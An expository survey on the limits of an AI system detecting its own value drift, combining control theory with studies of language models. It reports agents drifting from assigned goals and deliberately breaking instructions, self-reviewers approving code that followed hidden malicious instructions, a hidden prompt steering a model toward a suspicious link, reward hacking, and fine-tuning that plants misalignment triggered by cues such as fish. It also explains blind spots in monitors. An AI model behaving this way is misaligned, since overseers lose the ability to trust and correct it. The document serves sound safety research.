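# Limits on detecting one's own value drift from internal signals alone

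## What would it mean for a system to detect its own value drift?

Value drift is an unauthorised change over time in the goals a system actually pursues, measured against a stated standard. For example, an AI assistant might start out following its operator's instructions but, many tasks later, pursue some other goal. Operators would like the system to notice this change itself. The obvious method is to store a description of the intended goal inside the system and have it compare its conduct with that description. This detects only a gap between the two, so it misses drift when both change together. Work on the problem draws on control theory (the study of what measurements can reveal about a hidden state), the theory of computation, and experiments with language models.

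*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and worked from a file describing its own character. Under the original file, the agent was supposed to reason carefully and admit uncertainty. Under an edited version, it was supposed to give concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Tallam gave the agent five awkward decisions under each file, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. The score for decisive style rose from 2.0 under the original file to 7.0 under the edited one, while the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7.0 to 4.0. GPT-4.1 also scored how well each answer matched the file then in use. That score was 7.0 under both files, so a monitor that tracked only that score would have reported no change.

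After the agent had built up memories under the edited file, Tallam restored the original, and the match score dropped to 3.6. The score fell because the agent's conduct was again being compared with the old standard, even though that conduct had by then moved part of the way back (the decisive style scored 5.4).

This is a staged version of self-monitoring. The experimenter made the edit, a separate model did the scoring, and the test covered only five tasks on one model family. Still, the arrangement exists outside the experiment, since Aineko, the agent that prompted Tallam's work, can edit its own character files. This particular edit would be easy to catch, because anyone who kept both files could compare them line by line. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the person who changed the file had the right to do so, and the definitions have to start with that question.

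### Drift, revision and the record

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines drift relative to a standard of success, G, stipulated by a principal, the person or institution with the authority to set a system's goal. Drift is the distance between G and the system's operative goal, which is the goal it is really pursuing in its environment. A yes-or-no verdict depends only on whether that distance is zero. Read literally, this definition would also count a system whose operative goal differed from G from the start. Here, "value drift" has its ordinary sense of a gap that opens over time.

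When the principal changes G, that is an authorised revision, and any later drift is measured against the new G. Suppose a company tells its purchasing software to minimise emissions instead of cost. The software's behaviour changes completely, but it has not drifted. If the same software makes this switch after reading persuasive emails from suppliers, it has drifted, even though its purchases may be identical in both cases.

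By this definition, a change of goal can count as drift even if the new goal is no worse than the old one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) instructed coding agents to favour speed over security by relying on a cached login check instead of revalidating the user's credentials before each sensitive operation. They also planted comments in the code that argued for security. GPT-5 mini deliberately broke the instruction in 0% of runs at first and in 100% by the ninth of twelve tasks. Many engineers would prefer the agent's eventual behaviour, but it was still drift because nobody entitled to change the instruction had done so.

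The internal record is everything the system can read about itself and its inputs: states, outputs, logs, and observations. Li and colleagues include any readable specification or code, which is the most important part of the definition. Once the system can read its written instructions, they are part of the record, like its notes and memories, even though a person wrote them. The system can check its conduct against that text, but this doesn't establish whether the text still expresses what the principal wants.

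An internal monitor is any procedure whose verdict depends only on this record, wherever the procedure runs. A second model on another company's computers is an internal monitor if it reads the same logs and nothing else. The internal standard is the stored goal, rule or evaluator that the monitor uses for comparison. In Tallam's experiment, it was the character file.

An outside reference is information about the intended goal that the record does not already determine. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where this information enters, and their examples include an authenticated identity, reliable labels and an authorised specification. The system can read the information once it arrives, but the information then becomes part of the record. An outside reference from last year is therefore already in this year's record, and it may no longer be enough to show whether the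 system's values still match the intended goal.

### States, outputs and estimators

Control theory has useful terms for the same situation because they come with exact results. A state is the set of hidden quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how a system will behave from a given moment on. An output is a reading from the available instruments. An estimator is a procedure that uses the outputs over time and a model of how the system changes to produce a best guess at the state.

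For a ship without satellite navigation, the state includes position and velocity, and the outputs are readings from a compass and a log, the instrument that measures speed through the water. The navigator's estimator is dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds up speed and direction hour by hour. This works well in still water. In a steady current, the ship moves with the water around it, so the log gives the same reading as it would with no current. The error in the plotted position grows every hour, even though every instrument works perfectly. The navigator can correct it by sighting a lighthouse whose position is on the chart, but not by studying the log more closely.

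For a system that monitors itself, the state includes the operative goal and the internal standard, and the output is whatever part of that state the monitor can read. Tallam frames human oversight the same way. The agent has a full state x, the overseers see only a projection y = O(x), and the problem arises when drift in x grows much faster than the drift visible in y. For linear systems, a calculation called the rank test determines whether the outputs are enough to recover the state. Goals are harder to estimate than positions, partly because there is no agreed way to measure them, and an estimator has to work from the system's behavior and self-reports.

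### Information, computation and practice

The claim that a system cannot detect its own drift can mean several things, and arguments about it often switch between these meanings.

A system may be unable to detect its own value drift because its internal record doesn't show whether its goal has changed. Li and colleagues give the example of a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year. The entry looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader who has only the citing paper can't tell, however intelligent or patient, and someone has to search the literature. Similarly, if two possible histories leave the same record but the goal changed in only one of them, no internal monitor can be right about both, because the record lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

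A limit of computation is different because the record determines the answer, but no general procedure can work it out. A program's text and input determine whether it will ever stop, yet Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure answers that question correctly for every program. Li and colleagues apply the same limit to the question of whether a system will keep its goal forever. The limit does not apply to any fixed number of steps, since one can simulate them and check whether the goal changes.

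Other limits are practical. The record contains the answer and a workable procedure exists, but present systems fail to carry it out. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models write repairs for software bugs and then rate them. Working repairs outscored broken ones 99% of the time when the model reviewed them in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated each repair in the same reply that contained it. In another test, on code that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files, the change in framing made approval five times more likely. The action under review was the same in both framings, so the models had what they needed to judge it. The remedy is a better procedure, perhaps as simple as opening a new conversation.

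A model's failure to notice a change in itself in 2026 is weak evidence about its successors, because limits of practice tend to ease as models and methods improve. Improvement in models is equally weak evidence that a limit of information will ease, because if two histories leave the same record, even a more capable monitor can't determine from that record which one happened. Tallam's experiment raises both kinds of question. Whether the character file had changed was a matter of practice, since a saved copy would have settled it, but whether the change was authorised could be a matter of information. An edit by the operator and an edit by someone with the operator's stolen password might leave the same log entry, and then no monitor could distinguish them using the log alone.

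### Certifying that nothing has changed

Li and colleagues define a strict standard for detecting drift, which they call certification. Across all the runs that the stated assumptions allow, the monitor must return "no drift" if and only if there is none, so a single false alarm or miss means it does not certify.

Statistical detection is a weaker standard than certification. The monitor has to be right with a known probability over a stated range of situations or behaviours, called its coverage. Suppose the system has drifted in one out of every thousand runs that leave a certain record. A monitor that reports "no drift" for that record will be right 99.9% of the time, which may be good enough for many purposes. But it can't certify that the system hasn't drifted, and neither can any other method that uses only that record, because runs with and without drift both leave it.

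Proofs that certification is impossible therefore still allow a good deal of useful monitoring. But to obtain the figure of one in a thousand, someone must take a sample of such runs and find out, by means other than the record, which of them had drifted. Li and colleagues make the same point about audits, which need trusted labels to connect the internal signal to the outcome people care about. The sample must also resemble the monitor's real work. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when a model rated actions that another model or a person had produced, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of such examples will overrate it.

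### Evidence of drift in current systems

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in four language models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund, with an instruction either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. It then received emails and news items that pressed for the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the available budget spent on stocks suited to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably.

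Newer models do better on this test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran a version of it on models from 2025 and found almost no drift under similar pressure. They then had the newer models take over from an older one, GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Several picked up the drift from the inherited history, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. Some models identified the correct goal but still didn't fully pursue it.

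These results establish that drift happens, but not that it is undetectable from inside. If anything, they suggest that it is detectable, because the assigned goal stayed in the agent's instructions throughout and its history included the trades, which together were enough to see the departure. However, the goals came from instructions, and the experiments did not alter the models' weights (the numbers that training sets). Goals that a model acquires in training could behave differently, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge.

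In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape the values of its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that imperfect training could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. They ask the model not to undermine human correction "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning."

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use the term evaluator drift for changes in the criteria a self-improving system uses to judge its own updates. Some designs now make such changes deliberately. The method in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) alternates between revising an agent's harness, the software built around the model, and revising the rubric used to diagnose the agent's faults. This is sensible because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) explains, developers learn less from a fixed test as the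 agent improves. Other designs keep some principles fixed. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code, prompts and identity profile but cannot delete the core principles of its constitution. Several models review each change it makes to itself.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show what can happen when the evaluator changes along with the system it evaluates. They trained a small model on school mathematics, rewarding it only with its own current estimate of the probability that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then the model was filling its solutions with stock assurances that the answer had to be right, and as evaluator it accepted them. The experiment tested accuracy, not values. This difference matters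 because Rentschler and Roberts could detect the collapse only by checking against an answer key that the training never used.

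## When can a system's hidden state be worked out from what it can measure?

Rentschler and Roberts needed an answer key because they couldn't detect the collapse from the reward alone. Rudolf Kalman introduced the rank test around 1960 to determine in advance whether a set of measurements is enough to work out a system's hidden state. The test applies to linear systems, in which the next state and the measurements are both weighted sums of the numbers in the current state.

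### The rank test

The basic model has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The state x(t) is a list of n hidden numbers, and the output y(t) is the list of readings at time t. The matrix A determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and the matrix C determines how the readings depend on the state. The estimator is given A and C and has to find x from the readings. Lall shows in *Observability and state estimation* that known inputs, such as commands, don't affect the test, because the estimator can calculate their effect and subtract it. The basic model also leaves out noise, which makes the test easier to pass, since an estimator that can't find the state from perfect readings won't find it from noisy ones.

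The first reading is Cx(0). At the next step the state is Ax(0), so the second reading is CAx(0), the third is CA²x(0), and so on. Stacking C, CA, CA², ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix, O. Multiplying O by x(0) gives the first n readings.

Two starting states are indistinguishable if they give the same readings at every step. This happens exactly when multiplying their difference by O gives zero. The system is observable if no two different starting states are indistinguishable. The test is whether O has rank n, meaning n linearly independent rows.

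If n steps of readings can't distinguish two states, more steps won't either, according to a theorem in Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. This is because the nth power of A is always a weighted sum of the lower powers, so every later reading is a weighted sum of readings the estimator already has.

The differences between states that O turns into zeros form the unobservable subspace, and each one is an unobservable direction. Moving the state along such a direction doesn't change any of the readings, so they don't contain the information needed to tell the old state from the new one. Lall concludes that "no signal processing of any kind" can then recover the state.

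Whether a hidden state can be worked out can depend on when the measurements are taken. Dahleh and colleagues consider a particle that oscillates like a weight on a spring, with a sensor that reads only its position. One reading doesn't determine the velocity, but two usually do, because the distance the particle moves between them depends on how fast it was going. The exception is when the readings are a whole number of half-oscillations apart. At the second reading, the particle is then as far from its resting point as it was at the first, on one side or the other, whatever its velocity was. The velocity is therefore unobservable with that timing.

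A system can also pass the rank test and still give a very noisy estimate of its state. Suppose v and r are two fixed numbers, and one instrument measures v − r while another measures v − 0.9r, each with a noise variance (average squared error) of 0.01. The rank is 2, so the state is observable. But solving for v means taking ten times the second reading and subtracting nine times the first, which raises the variance to 1.81. This is a practical limit that more data can overcome, since averaging a hundred readings from each instrument brings the variance down to 0.018. If both instruments measured v − r, no amount of averaging would separate v from r.

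### When the unobservable part dies away

A system's state can sometimes be estimated even if the system fails the rank test. A cup of tea left out since yesterday is at room temperature now, however hot it was at first, so we can know its temperature without measuring it. Control engineers call a system detectable if every unobservable part of its state dies away by itself like this. Lecture notes from UC Irvine show that an estimator can then guess the unobservable part, and the error in the guess shrinks exponentially.

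If random disturbances keep arriving, the error stays within bounds but doesn't shrink to zero. The usual estimator here is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the model and then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. UC Berkeley's *Kalman Filters Stationary Properties and LQR-KF Duality* states the theorem that the filter's error variance settles at a finite level if the system is detectable. If the system isn't detectable, no estimator's error reliably dies down.

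### A value and a standard that both wander

The simplest model of self-monitoring has two numbers, the value v that a system acts on and the internal standard r that it stores. Both start at 0, the intended goal. At every step, each number changes by an independent random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so a typical change is about 0.1. The system measures only the gap, v − r, with a noise variance of 0.01. Tallam's match score measured roughly the same gap.

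Both numbers change only when pushed, so A is the identity matrix. The measurement matrix C is the single row (1, −1). Both rows of the observability matrix are therefore (1, −1), so its rank is 1, but observability requires rank 2. The unobservable direction is (1, 1), so adding 5 to both v and r, for example, changes nothing that the system can measure.

The rank test is stricter than necessary for a monitor, however, which doesn't need r itself. An estimator can sometimes recover one combination of the hidden numbers even when it can't recover all of them. It can do this exactly when the combination is a weighted sum of the rows of O. The gap v − r is such a sum, but v alone is not, since no multiple of (1, −1) equals (1, 0).

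The remaining uncertainty is easier to see if we replace v and r with their gap, d = v − r, and their sum, s = v + r. The pushes add 0.02 to the variance of both d and s at every step. Because the pushes to v and r have equal variance, d and s move independently, so the readings provide information only about d.

If P is the filter's variance for the gap d after one reading, the next pushes raise it to P + 0.02. The next reading then cuts it to 0.01 × (P + 0.02) / (P + 0.03). These two effects balance when P is about 0.007, and it stays there indefinitely. Nothing reduces the variance of s, which reaches 2.00 after 100 steps. Since v is half of s + d, its variance is then (2.00 + 0.007) / 4, or about 0.50. Without monitoring, it would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.00.

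| What the system measures | Variance of v after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The gap, with noise variance 0.01 | 0.502 | 5.002 |
| The gap, with no noise | 0.500 | 5.000 |
| The gap, when identical pushes move v and r | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| The gap, plus one outside reading of v at the end | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |

Monitoring the gap between v and r halves the variance of v. If a gap of 0.4 opens, the best guess is that v has risen by 0.2 and r has fallen by 0.2, because the model makes both equally likely to move. But the variance of v still grows by 0.005 at every step without limit, and a perfect gauge would reduce it after 100 steps only from 0.502 to 0.500. The halving also depends on the pushes to v and r being independent. If the same pushes move both numbers, the gap never opens, and monitoring it gives no information about v.

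A single outside reading of v, with the same noise variance of 0.01, reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 50. In the rank test, the reading adds the row (1, 0) to the measurements and raises the rank to 2. Because the system already has a measurement of the gap, the reading also reduces the variance of the standard, r, to about 0.017. Both variances then start to grow again, so the operator has to repeat the reading at intervals that depend on how much error is acceptable.

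The usual check on a Kalman filter would not reveal the problem. When the filter has the right model, its prediction errors are white noise, meaning that earlier errors don't help predict later ones, so engineers look for patterns in the errors as a sign that something is wrong. In this example the errors depend only on the gap between v and r, so a steady push that moved both together would not create a pattern.

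Suppose each step first pulls both numbers a tenth of the way back towards 0, before the random pushes are added. The direction (1, 1) is still unobservable, but the system is now detectable because a shared displacement fades on its own. The variance of v settles at about 0.028 instead of growing. For an AI system, someone would have to build in such a pull, and it would have to keep working despite whatever is changing the values.

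Real values are not single numbers, and drift may not arrive as random pushes of known size. An estimator that has to treat drift as an unknown input, with no statistics about it, is in a worse position than this one. But the unobservable direction comes from what the system measures, so modeling the pushes more realistically wouldn't remove it.

### Nonlinear systems

Most systems of interest, including language models, are nonlinear. In *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, Hermann and Krener (1977) extended the theory to such systems. They define two states as indistinguishable if both produce the same outputs under every permitted series of inputs. In a linear system, if one series of inputs separates two states, every series does. In a nonlinear system, two states may look identical under one series and different under another, so a monitor that only observes may miss a difference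 that a well-chosen test input would reveal.

Hermann and Krener also found a counterpart to the rank test. It uses a list of the measurements, their rates of change under each constant input, the rates of change of those rates, and so on. If every small change in the state would alter at least one item on the list, the outputs are enough to tell the state apart from its near neighbours. For linear systems, this condition reduces to Kalman's.

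Passing this test shows only that nearby states can be told apart. In one of their examples, a point moves along a line and the instruments show the sine and cosine of its position. Any small movement changes the readings, but positions exactly one full cycle apart give the same readings forever. A wall clock likewise shows a change of one minute but not a change of twelve hours, and someone can count the full turns only by watching it without a break. A self-monitor that is sensitive to small changes may therefore still miss a large one, especially if the change happened while the monitor was off.

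### How an estimator becomes falsely confident

With the right model, the filter in the two-number example correctly calculates the uncertainty in its estimate of v, giving a variance of 0.50. Nonlinear estimators often get this uncertainty wrong. The best-studied case is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it.

Suppose the robot has no compass or satellite fix and measures only where landmarks lie relative to itself. Sliding or turning the whole map together with the robot leaves every measurement unchanged. On a flat floor this gives three unobservable directions, two for sliding and one for turning. The robot's map and its estimate of its own position and heading can therefore share an error that it cannot detect, just as v and r can.

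The standard estimator for this problem, the extended Kalman filter, replaces the curved relations between positions and measurements with straight-line approximations around its latest estimate. A small turn moves each landmark sideways in proportion to its distance from the pivot, so the pattern of movements that makes up a turn depends on where the landmarks are. The filter calculates this pattern from its estimated positions, which it revises after every reading. The pattern that its equations treat as invisible to the sensors therefore changes slightly from step to step, and no single pattern is invisible at every step. As a result, the equations have only two unobservable directions, while the real problem has three, and the filter's calculated uncertainty about the robot's heading steadily shrinks even though no measurement contained any information about it.

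*Affine EKF* (2024) credits Julier and Uhlmann with discovering this overconfidence. They found that the filter understates its uncertainty even when the vehicle is standing still. Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis traced the problem to observability in work published in 2010. Researchers have since found the same fault in legged robots, projectile tracking, and navigation by camera and motion sensor. *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) describes the general mechanism behind the mismatch as still unclear and most existing remedies as case-by-case.

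In the earlier example with two instruments, suppose v and r are fixed but unknown and every reading measures v − r, but the estimator's model wrongly treats every second reading as a measurement of v − 0.9r. The model passes the rank test, and after 200 readings the estimator reports v with a variance of 0.018, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. If v and r are both 5, the readings average zero and the estimate of v is about 0, with the same reported variance. The readings can't determine v at all, but an error of 0.1 in one coefficient makes the wrong estimate look precise, and further readings would only make it look more precise.

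Some of these problems have a remedy. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (2019) measures the estimation error in coordinates chosen so that the unobservable directions don't depend on the current estimate. It includes a proof that the filter's information along those directions then never increases. But the designer has to know the unobservable directions beforehand to choose the coordinates. For robot mapping, they follow from geometry. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model's values, so a model's reported high confidence that its values haven't changed is weak evidence on its own.

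### Are language models observable?

Liu, Soatto and colleagues say they were the first to ask this question, in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024). They treated the state as the model's context window, the most recent tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can process at once. At each step the model computes its internal activations from the window, picks the next token, adds it at one end and drops the oldest token from the other.

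Their first theorem follows almost directly. If the window holds c tokens, a reader who has watched the model produce c tokens has seen everything in the window and can reconstruct the state. This holds for any model whose steps are deterministic. A reader who also saw the original prompt knows the state from the start. Otherwise the prompt may be impossible to recover, but by then it has dropped out of the window and no longer affects what the model does. Dahleh and colleagues make the same distinction for linear systems, where the final state can sometimes be found when the initial state can't. For value drift, the current state is usually the one that matters.

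The second theorem covers models that feed a continuous vector, rather than a token from a fixed vocabulary, back into themselves. Liu and colleagues proved that such a model can be built so that its output is constant whatever state it starts from. This shows that unobservable designs exist, but not how common they are.

A system prompt that the provider places before the conversation and hides from the user has a similar effect in ordinary models. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both small by present standards. They paired 100 different one-token system prompts with the same user prompt, always let the model pick its most likely next token, and examined up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of system prompts that led to identical text made up 35% of the total in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was an average of ten random tokens, which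 didn't correspond to any word, the figures were 70% for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B.

The user can reduce this ambiguity by choosing a suitable prompt. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to make GPT-2 respond differently to different system prompts, and the largest group of indistinguishable system prompts fell to about 1% of the possibilities. This fits Hermann and Krener's definition, since the right input can separate states that other inputs don't. It is not known whether a better prompt could separate all of them.

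The provider can also exploit the ambiguity. In one demonstration, a user asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous. The model began its answer with the same sentence whether its hidden prompt was harmless or specially optimised, but with the optimised prompt it then told the reader to visit a suspicious link. A test that ended after the first sentence would have passed both versions. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on graphics cards that were already old. In a linear system with n hidden numbers, any difference that will ever appear does so within the first n readings, but a language model has no such stopping point.

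These results concern an outside reader. A model that monitors itself has the hidden prompt in its internal record, though it may be unable to tell whether its principal authorised the prompt. The theorems also assume that the model's weights stay fixed. If further training changed the weights, and the goals with them, the reader could still reconstruct every token in the window without knowing about the change.

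Later work on observability in language models has often used Mamba, a family of models that carry a fixed-size hidden state from token to token and have their own A and C matrices. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), high observability means that the hidden state strongly affects the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. *GHOST* (2026) rates parts of the hidden state by how far the inputs move them and how much they affect later outputs, to help decide which parts to remove. A survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), describes Mamba variants whose matrices are arranged to make observability explicit, and reports that they predict text better and train more efficiently.

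For these purposes, a part of the state that never affects the output can be ignored. In self-monitoring, however, unobservable drift can still be harmful, because observability is relative to a particular set of readings. In the two-number example, v governs what the system does in the world, but the system measures only the gap. A change that leaves the gap the same can still have large effects elsewhere.

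*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether a model's internal state can be read. The experiment trained a small transformer on symbols from two independent random processes, each with a hidden state that changes over time. It used artificial processes because one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about their hidden states after each symbol, whereas natural language provides no exact belief to compare a readout with. A linear readout of the transformer's activations accounted for about 99% of the variation in one of these beliefs.

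## Which kinds of value drift leave no trace in the system's own record?

The rank test needs equations for how a system's state changes, and nobody has such equations for a language model's values. Li and colleagues proved a result that requires only a description of which runs of the system are possible and what record each one would leave.

### Two runs with one record

Call the internal record σ, and let E stand for the relevant facts outside it, such as which machine a network address leads to. The amount of drift, δ(σ, E), depends on both, because what a system is really pursuing can depend on facts it can't read. Li and colleagues make two assumptions:

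- A1: Two possible runs leave the same record σ in different surroundings, E and E′. There is no drift in E, but there is some in E′.
- A2: The monitor's verdict depends only on σ and on fixed settings of the system.

Proposition 1 is that no such monitor can certify the absence of drift. The monitor reads σ in both runs, so it must return the same verdict for both. That verdict is wrong in E′ if it is "no drift" and wrong in E if it is "drift".

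The proof assumes no limit on the monitor's computing power, so even a monitor that could solve the halting problem would fail. Adding monitors doesn't help either. If a hundred models read the same log and vote, each votes the same way in both runs, so the panel reaches the same verdict. Choosing at random also fails. A monitor that reports "no drift" with probability 0.7 whenever it reads σ will be right 70% of the time in E and 30% of the time in E′, and the two figures add up to 100% whatever probability it uses.

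Li and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to update a particular service but can reach it only through a deployment alias, a name that other software translates into an actual destination. In one run the alias leads to the intended service, and in another it has changed and leads to a different one. The agent's program, its inputs and every reply it receives are the same in both runs, so when it updates the wrong service, its log looks exactly like the log of a successful update.

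Li and colleagues count this as value drift, even though nothing inside the agent has changed, because they define the operative goal by what the agent's representation refers to in the world. Someone who defines goals by what is inside the system would call it a mistake of fact. The proof works either way, because it requires only two runs with the same record and different correct verdicts.

### Do such pairs exist in practice?

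The proof takes a few lines, so nearly all the substance is in A1. Li and colleagues write that A1 "must be established for the deployment under study", and that setting a goal from outside doesn't by itself produce a pair of runs with the same record but different verdicts. For example, if a program has to sort a list and its record contains the list before and after, we can tell from the record whether it succeeded. If no such pair is possible, a correct monitor exists at least in principle, since each record has only one right answer. Writing that monitor may still be impractical or even impossible.

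A1 is also harder to satisfy than it appears from the alias example. If the wrong service gave a different version number in even one reply, the two records would differ. Real services rarely behave identically, and a suspicious agent could keep sending queries until it found a difference. The records are more likely to stay identical if the agent can't choose its own queries, or if an attacker copies the right service's replies.

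Someone also has to decide which runs count as possible. An operator who assumes that aliases never change rules out the pair, so a monitor can certify the agent, but that certification is reliable only if the assumption is true.

Many blind spots in monitoring involve drift that does leave a trace in the record. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) considers a monitor that raises an alarm only when an agent takes a forbidden action. An agent can move far from its original mix of actions without triggering the alarm, as long as it takes only permitted ones. The paper illustrates this with a 300-step simulation, comparing the first 50 steps with the last 50. A second monitor, which measures how far the current mix of actions has moved from the original, detects the change from the same log.

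### Values and standard that move together

As in the two-number example, a monitor that measures only the gap between values and standard misses any movement they share. Developers sometimes have good reasons to let both move. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a fixed evaluator becomes unreliable as the system it scores moves away from the evaluator's training data. Updating the two together solves this problem, but the survey warns that without external grounding they can settle on shared shortcuts instead of the intended objective. Some newer methods train the evaluator against tricks the system has learned, which should help with those that someone has recognised as tricks.

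Even when the scores change, they don't show whether the system or the judge scoring it has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests methods for telling the two apart. The experimenters changed the judge by replacing it with a smaller model, or by giving the same model a harsher prompt that told it to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure between two. Scores can fall because the answers got worse or because the judge got stricter. If the answers get worse while the judge gets more lenient, the scores may not change.

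Shared drift often leaves a trace elsewhere in the record. A saved copy of the old standard would show the change, as it would have with Tallam's character file. Rescoring old answers whose correct scores are known would reveal a change in the judge. The trace disappears if the system overwrites the old standard and keeps nothing else from before the change. Shared drift matters because it changes what the system does.

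### A goal that comes to refer to something else

In the alias example, the goal's wording stays the same but its target changes. More ordinary mistakes about targets are visible in the record. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an agent whose plan pairs actions with targets. It classes a step as a "bind" error if the agent took the planned action on the wrong target, and as "abandon" if the agent neither took the planned action nor reached the planned target. An agent could therefore make many bind errors without abandoning its plan. The log contains both the intended target and the one the agent reached, so comparing them reveals the error.

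That comparison wouldn't catch the changed alias. The agent meant to act on whatever the alias named, and it did, so the step would count as matching the plan. Finding the error requires information about what the alias actually points to.

What a goal refers to can also change because the system improves its model of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that designers may state an agent's goal in terms of the objects in its model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to decide what the goal means before it can plan.

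Suppose a conservation agency tells its software to protect a certain species of bird, and biologists later split that species into two. The software could protect both new species, or only the one that kept the old name. Its record shows that the classification changed and which interpretation the software chose, but may not show which one the agency wants. The same record would fit either an agency that cares about every bird formerly under the name or one that cares about the species as biologists now define it. The software could therefore choose wrongly even if its reasoning is sound, and the simplest remedy is to ask the agency.

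This kind of drift matters whenever the two readings lead to different actions. If the birds all live in the same wood and need the same protection, leaving the ambiguity unresolved does no harm.

### Unchanged instructions, different readings

A system can keep its instructions word for word but start to apply them differently. The best evidence comes from language models that judge people's work, because researchers can give two versions of a model the same instructions and material.

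*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had successive versions of several models review the same research papers. Under one wording of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%, while two Gemini versions accepted 92% and 29%. Adding that about 30% of submissions are accepted, and that ratings should reflect this, didn't narrow the gap between the Opus versions, which then accepted 92% and 12%. Rewording the instructions or changing the software around the model moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, less than the gap between versions, which stayed between 43 and 79 points.

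*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined a system that scores research proposals and selects the top 30%. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, with the same prompt and score threshold, changed 59% of the selection. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Anyone who plotted the scores would notice that, but the new scores alone wouldn't show which proposals the old judge would have chosen.

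Such changes are often easy to detect with the right comparison. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) predicted "silent drift", in which a new version of a model would mark essays more harshly or leniently while agreeing with the reference grades about as well as before. The prediction failed. Severity shifted in all five version changes, and agreement clearly shifted in four of them. For example, the agreement score fell by roughly 0.11 between two versions of Claude Sonnet and rose by about 0.15 between two versions of Amazon's Nova. The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one company's models.

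These changes were obvious because both versions marked the same essays. In ordinary use, a marker sees new essays every month, so if its average mark falls, its log of marks can't show whether the essays got worse or the marking got stricter. Rereading the instructions won't help, because a system that has come to read "minor error" more strictly will still judge that its marks fit them.

A change in how a system interprets its instructions can do as much damage as a change in the instructions themselves, as the acceptance rates show. Failure to detect such a change is usually a practical limit, because the same test material gives different results before and after. The information needed to detect the change is missing only if the record contains no such material, or if nobody knows what the right results were.

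### Situations the system hasn't met

Some drift affects only what a system would do in circumstances that haven't yet arisen. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced examples by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions unrelated to code less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. Adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code, raised the rates to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code in training, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

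In another experiment, models were trained on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. A version of GPT-4o trained on a set of recipes that was 20% poisonous gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. It was also as accurate as the original model on a standard test of truthfulness.

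If this model works for a year and nobody mentions fish or the sea, its conversation log could match that of a model without the problem. An inspector with access to the training data would have a clue, and comparing the weights would show that something had changed. But a language model in ordinary use can't read its own weights or training data, so neither would be in its record.

To expose this drift, someone has to test the model in the relevant situation. A tester who knows about the fish recipes can guess which situation that is, but anyone else has to search a huge range of possible prompts. Further training on good examples can make the search harder. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained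 cues related to code.

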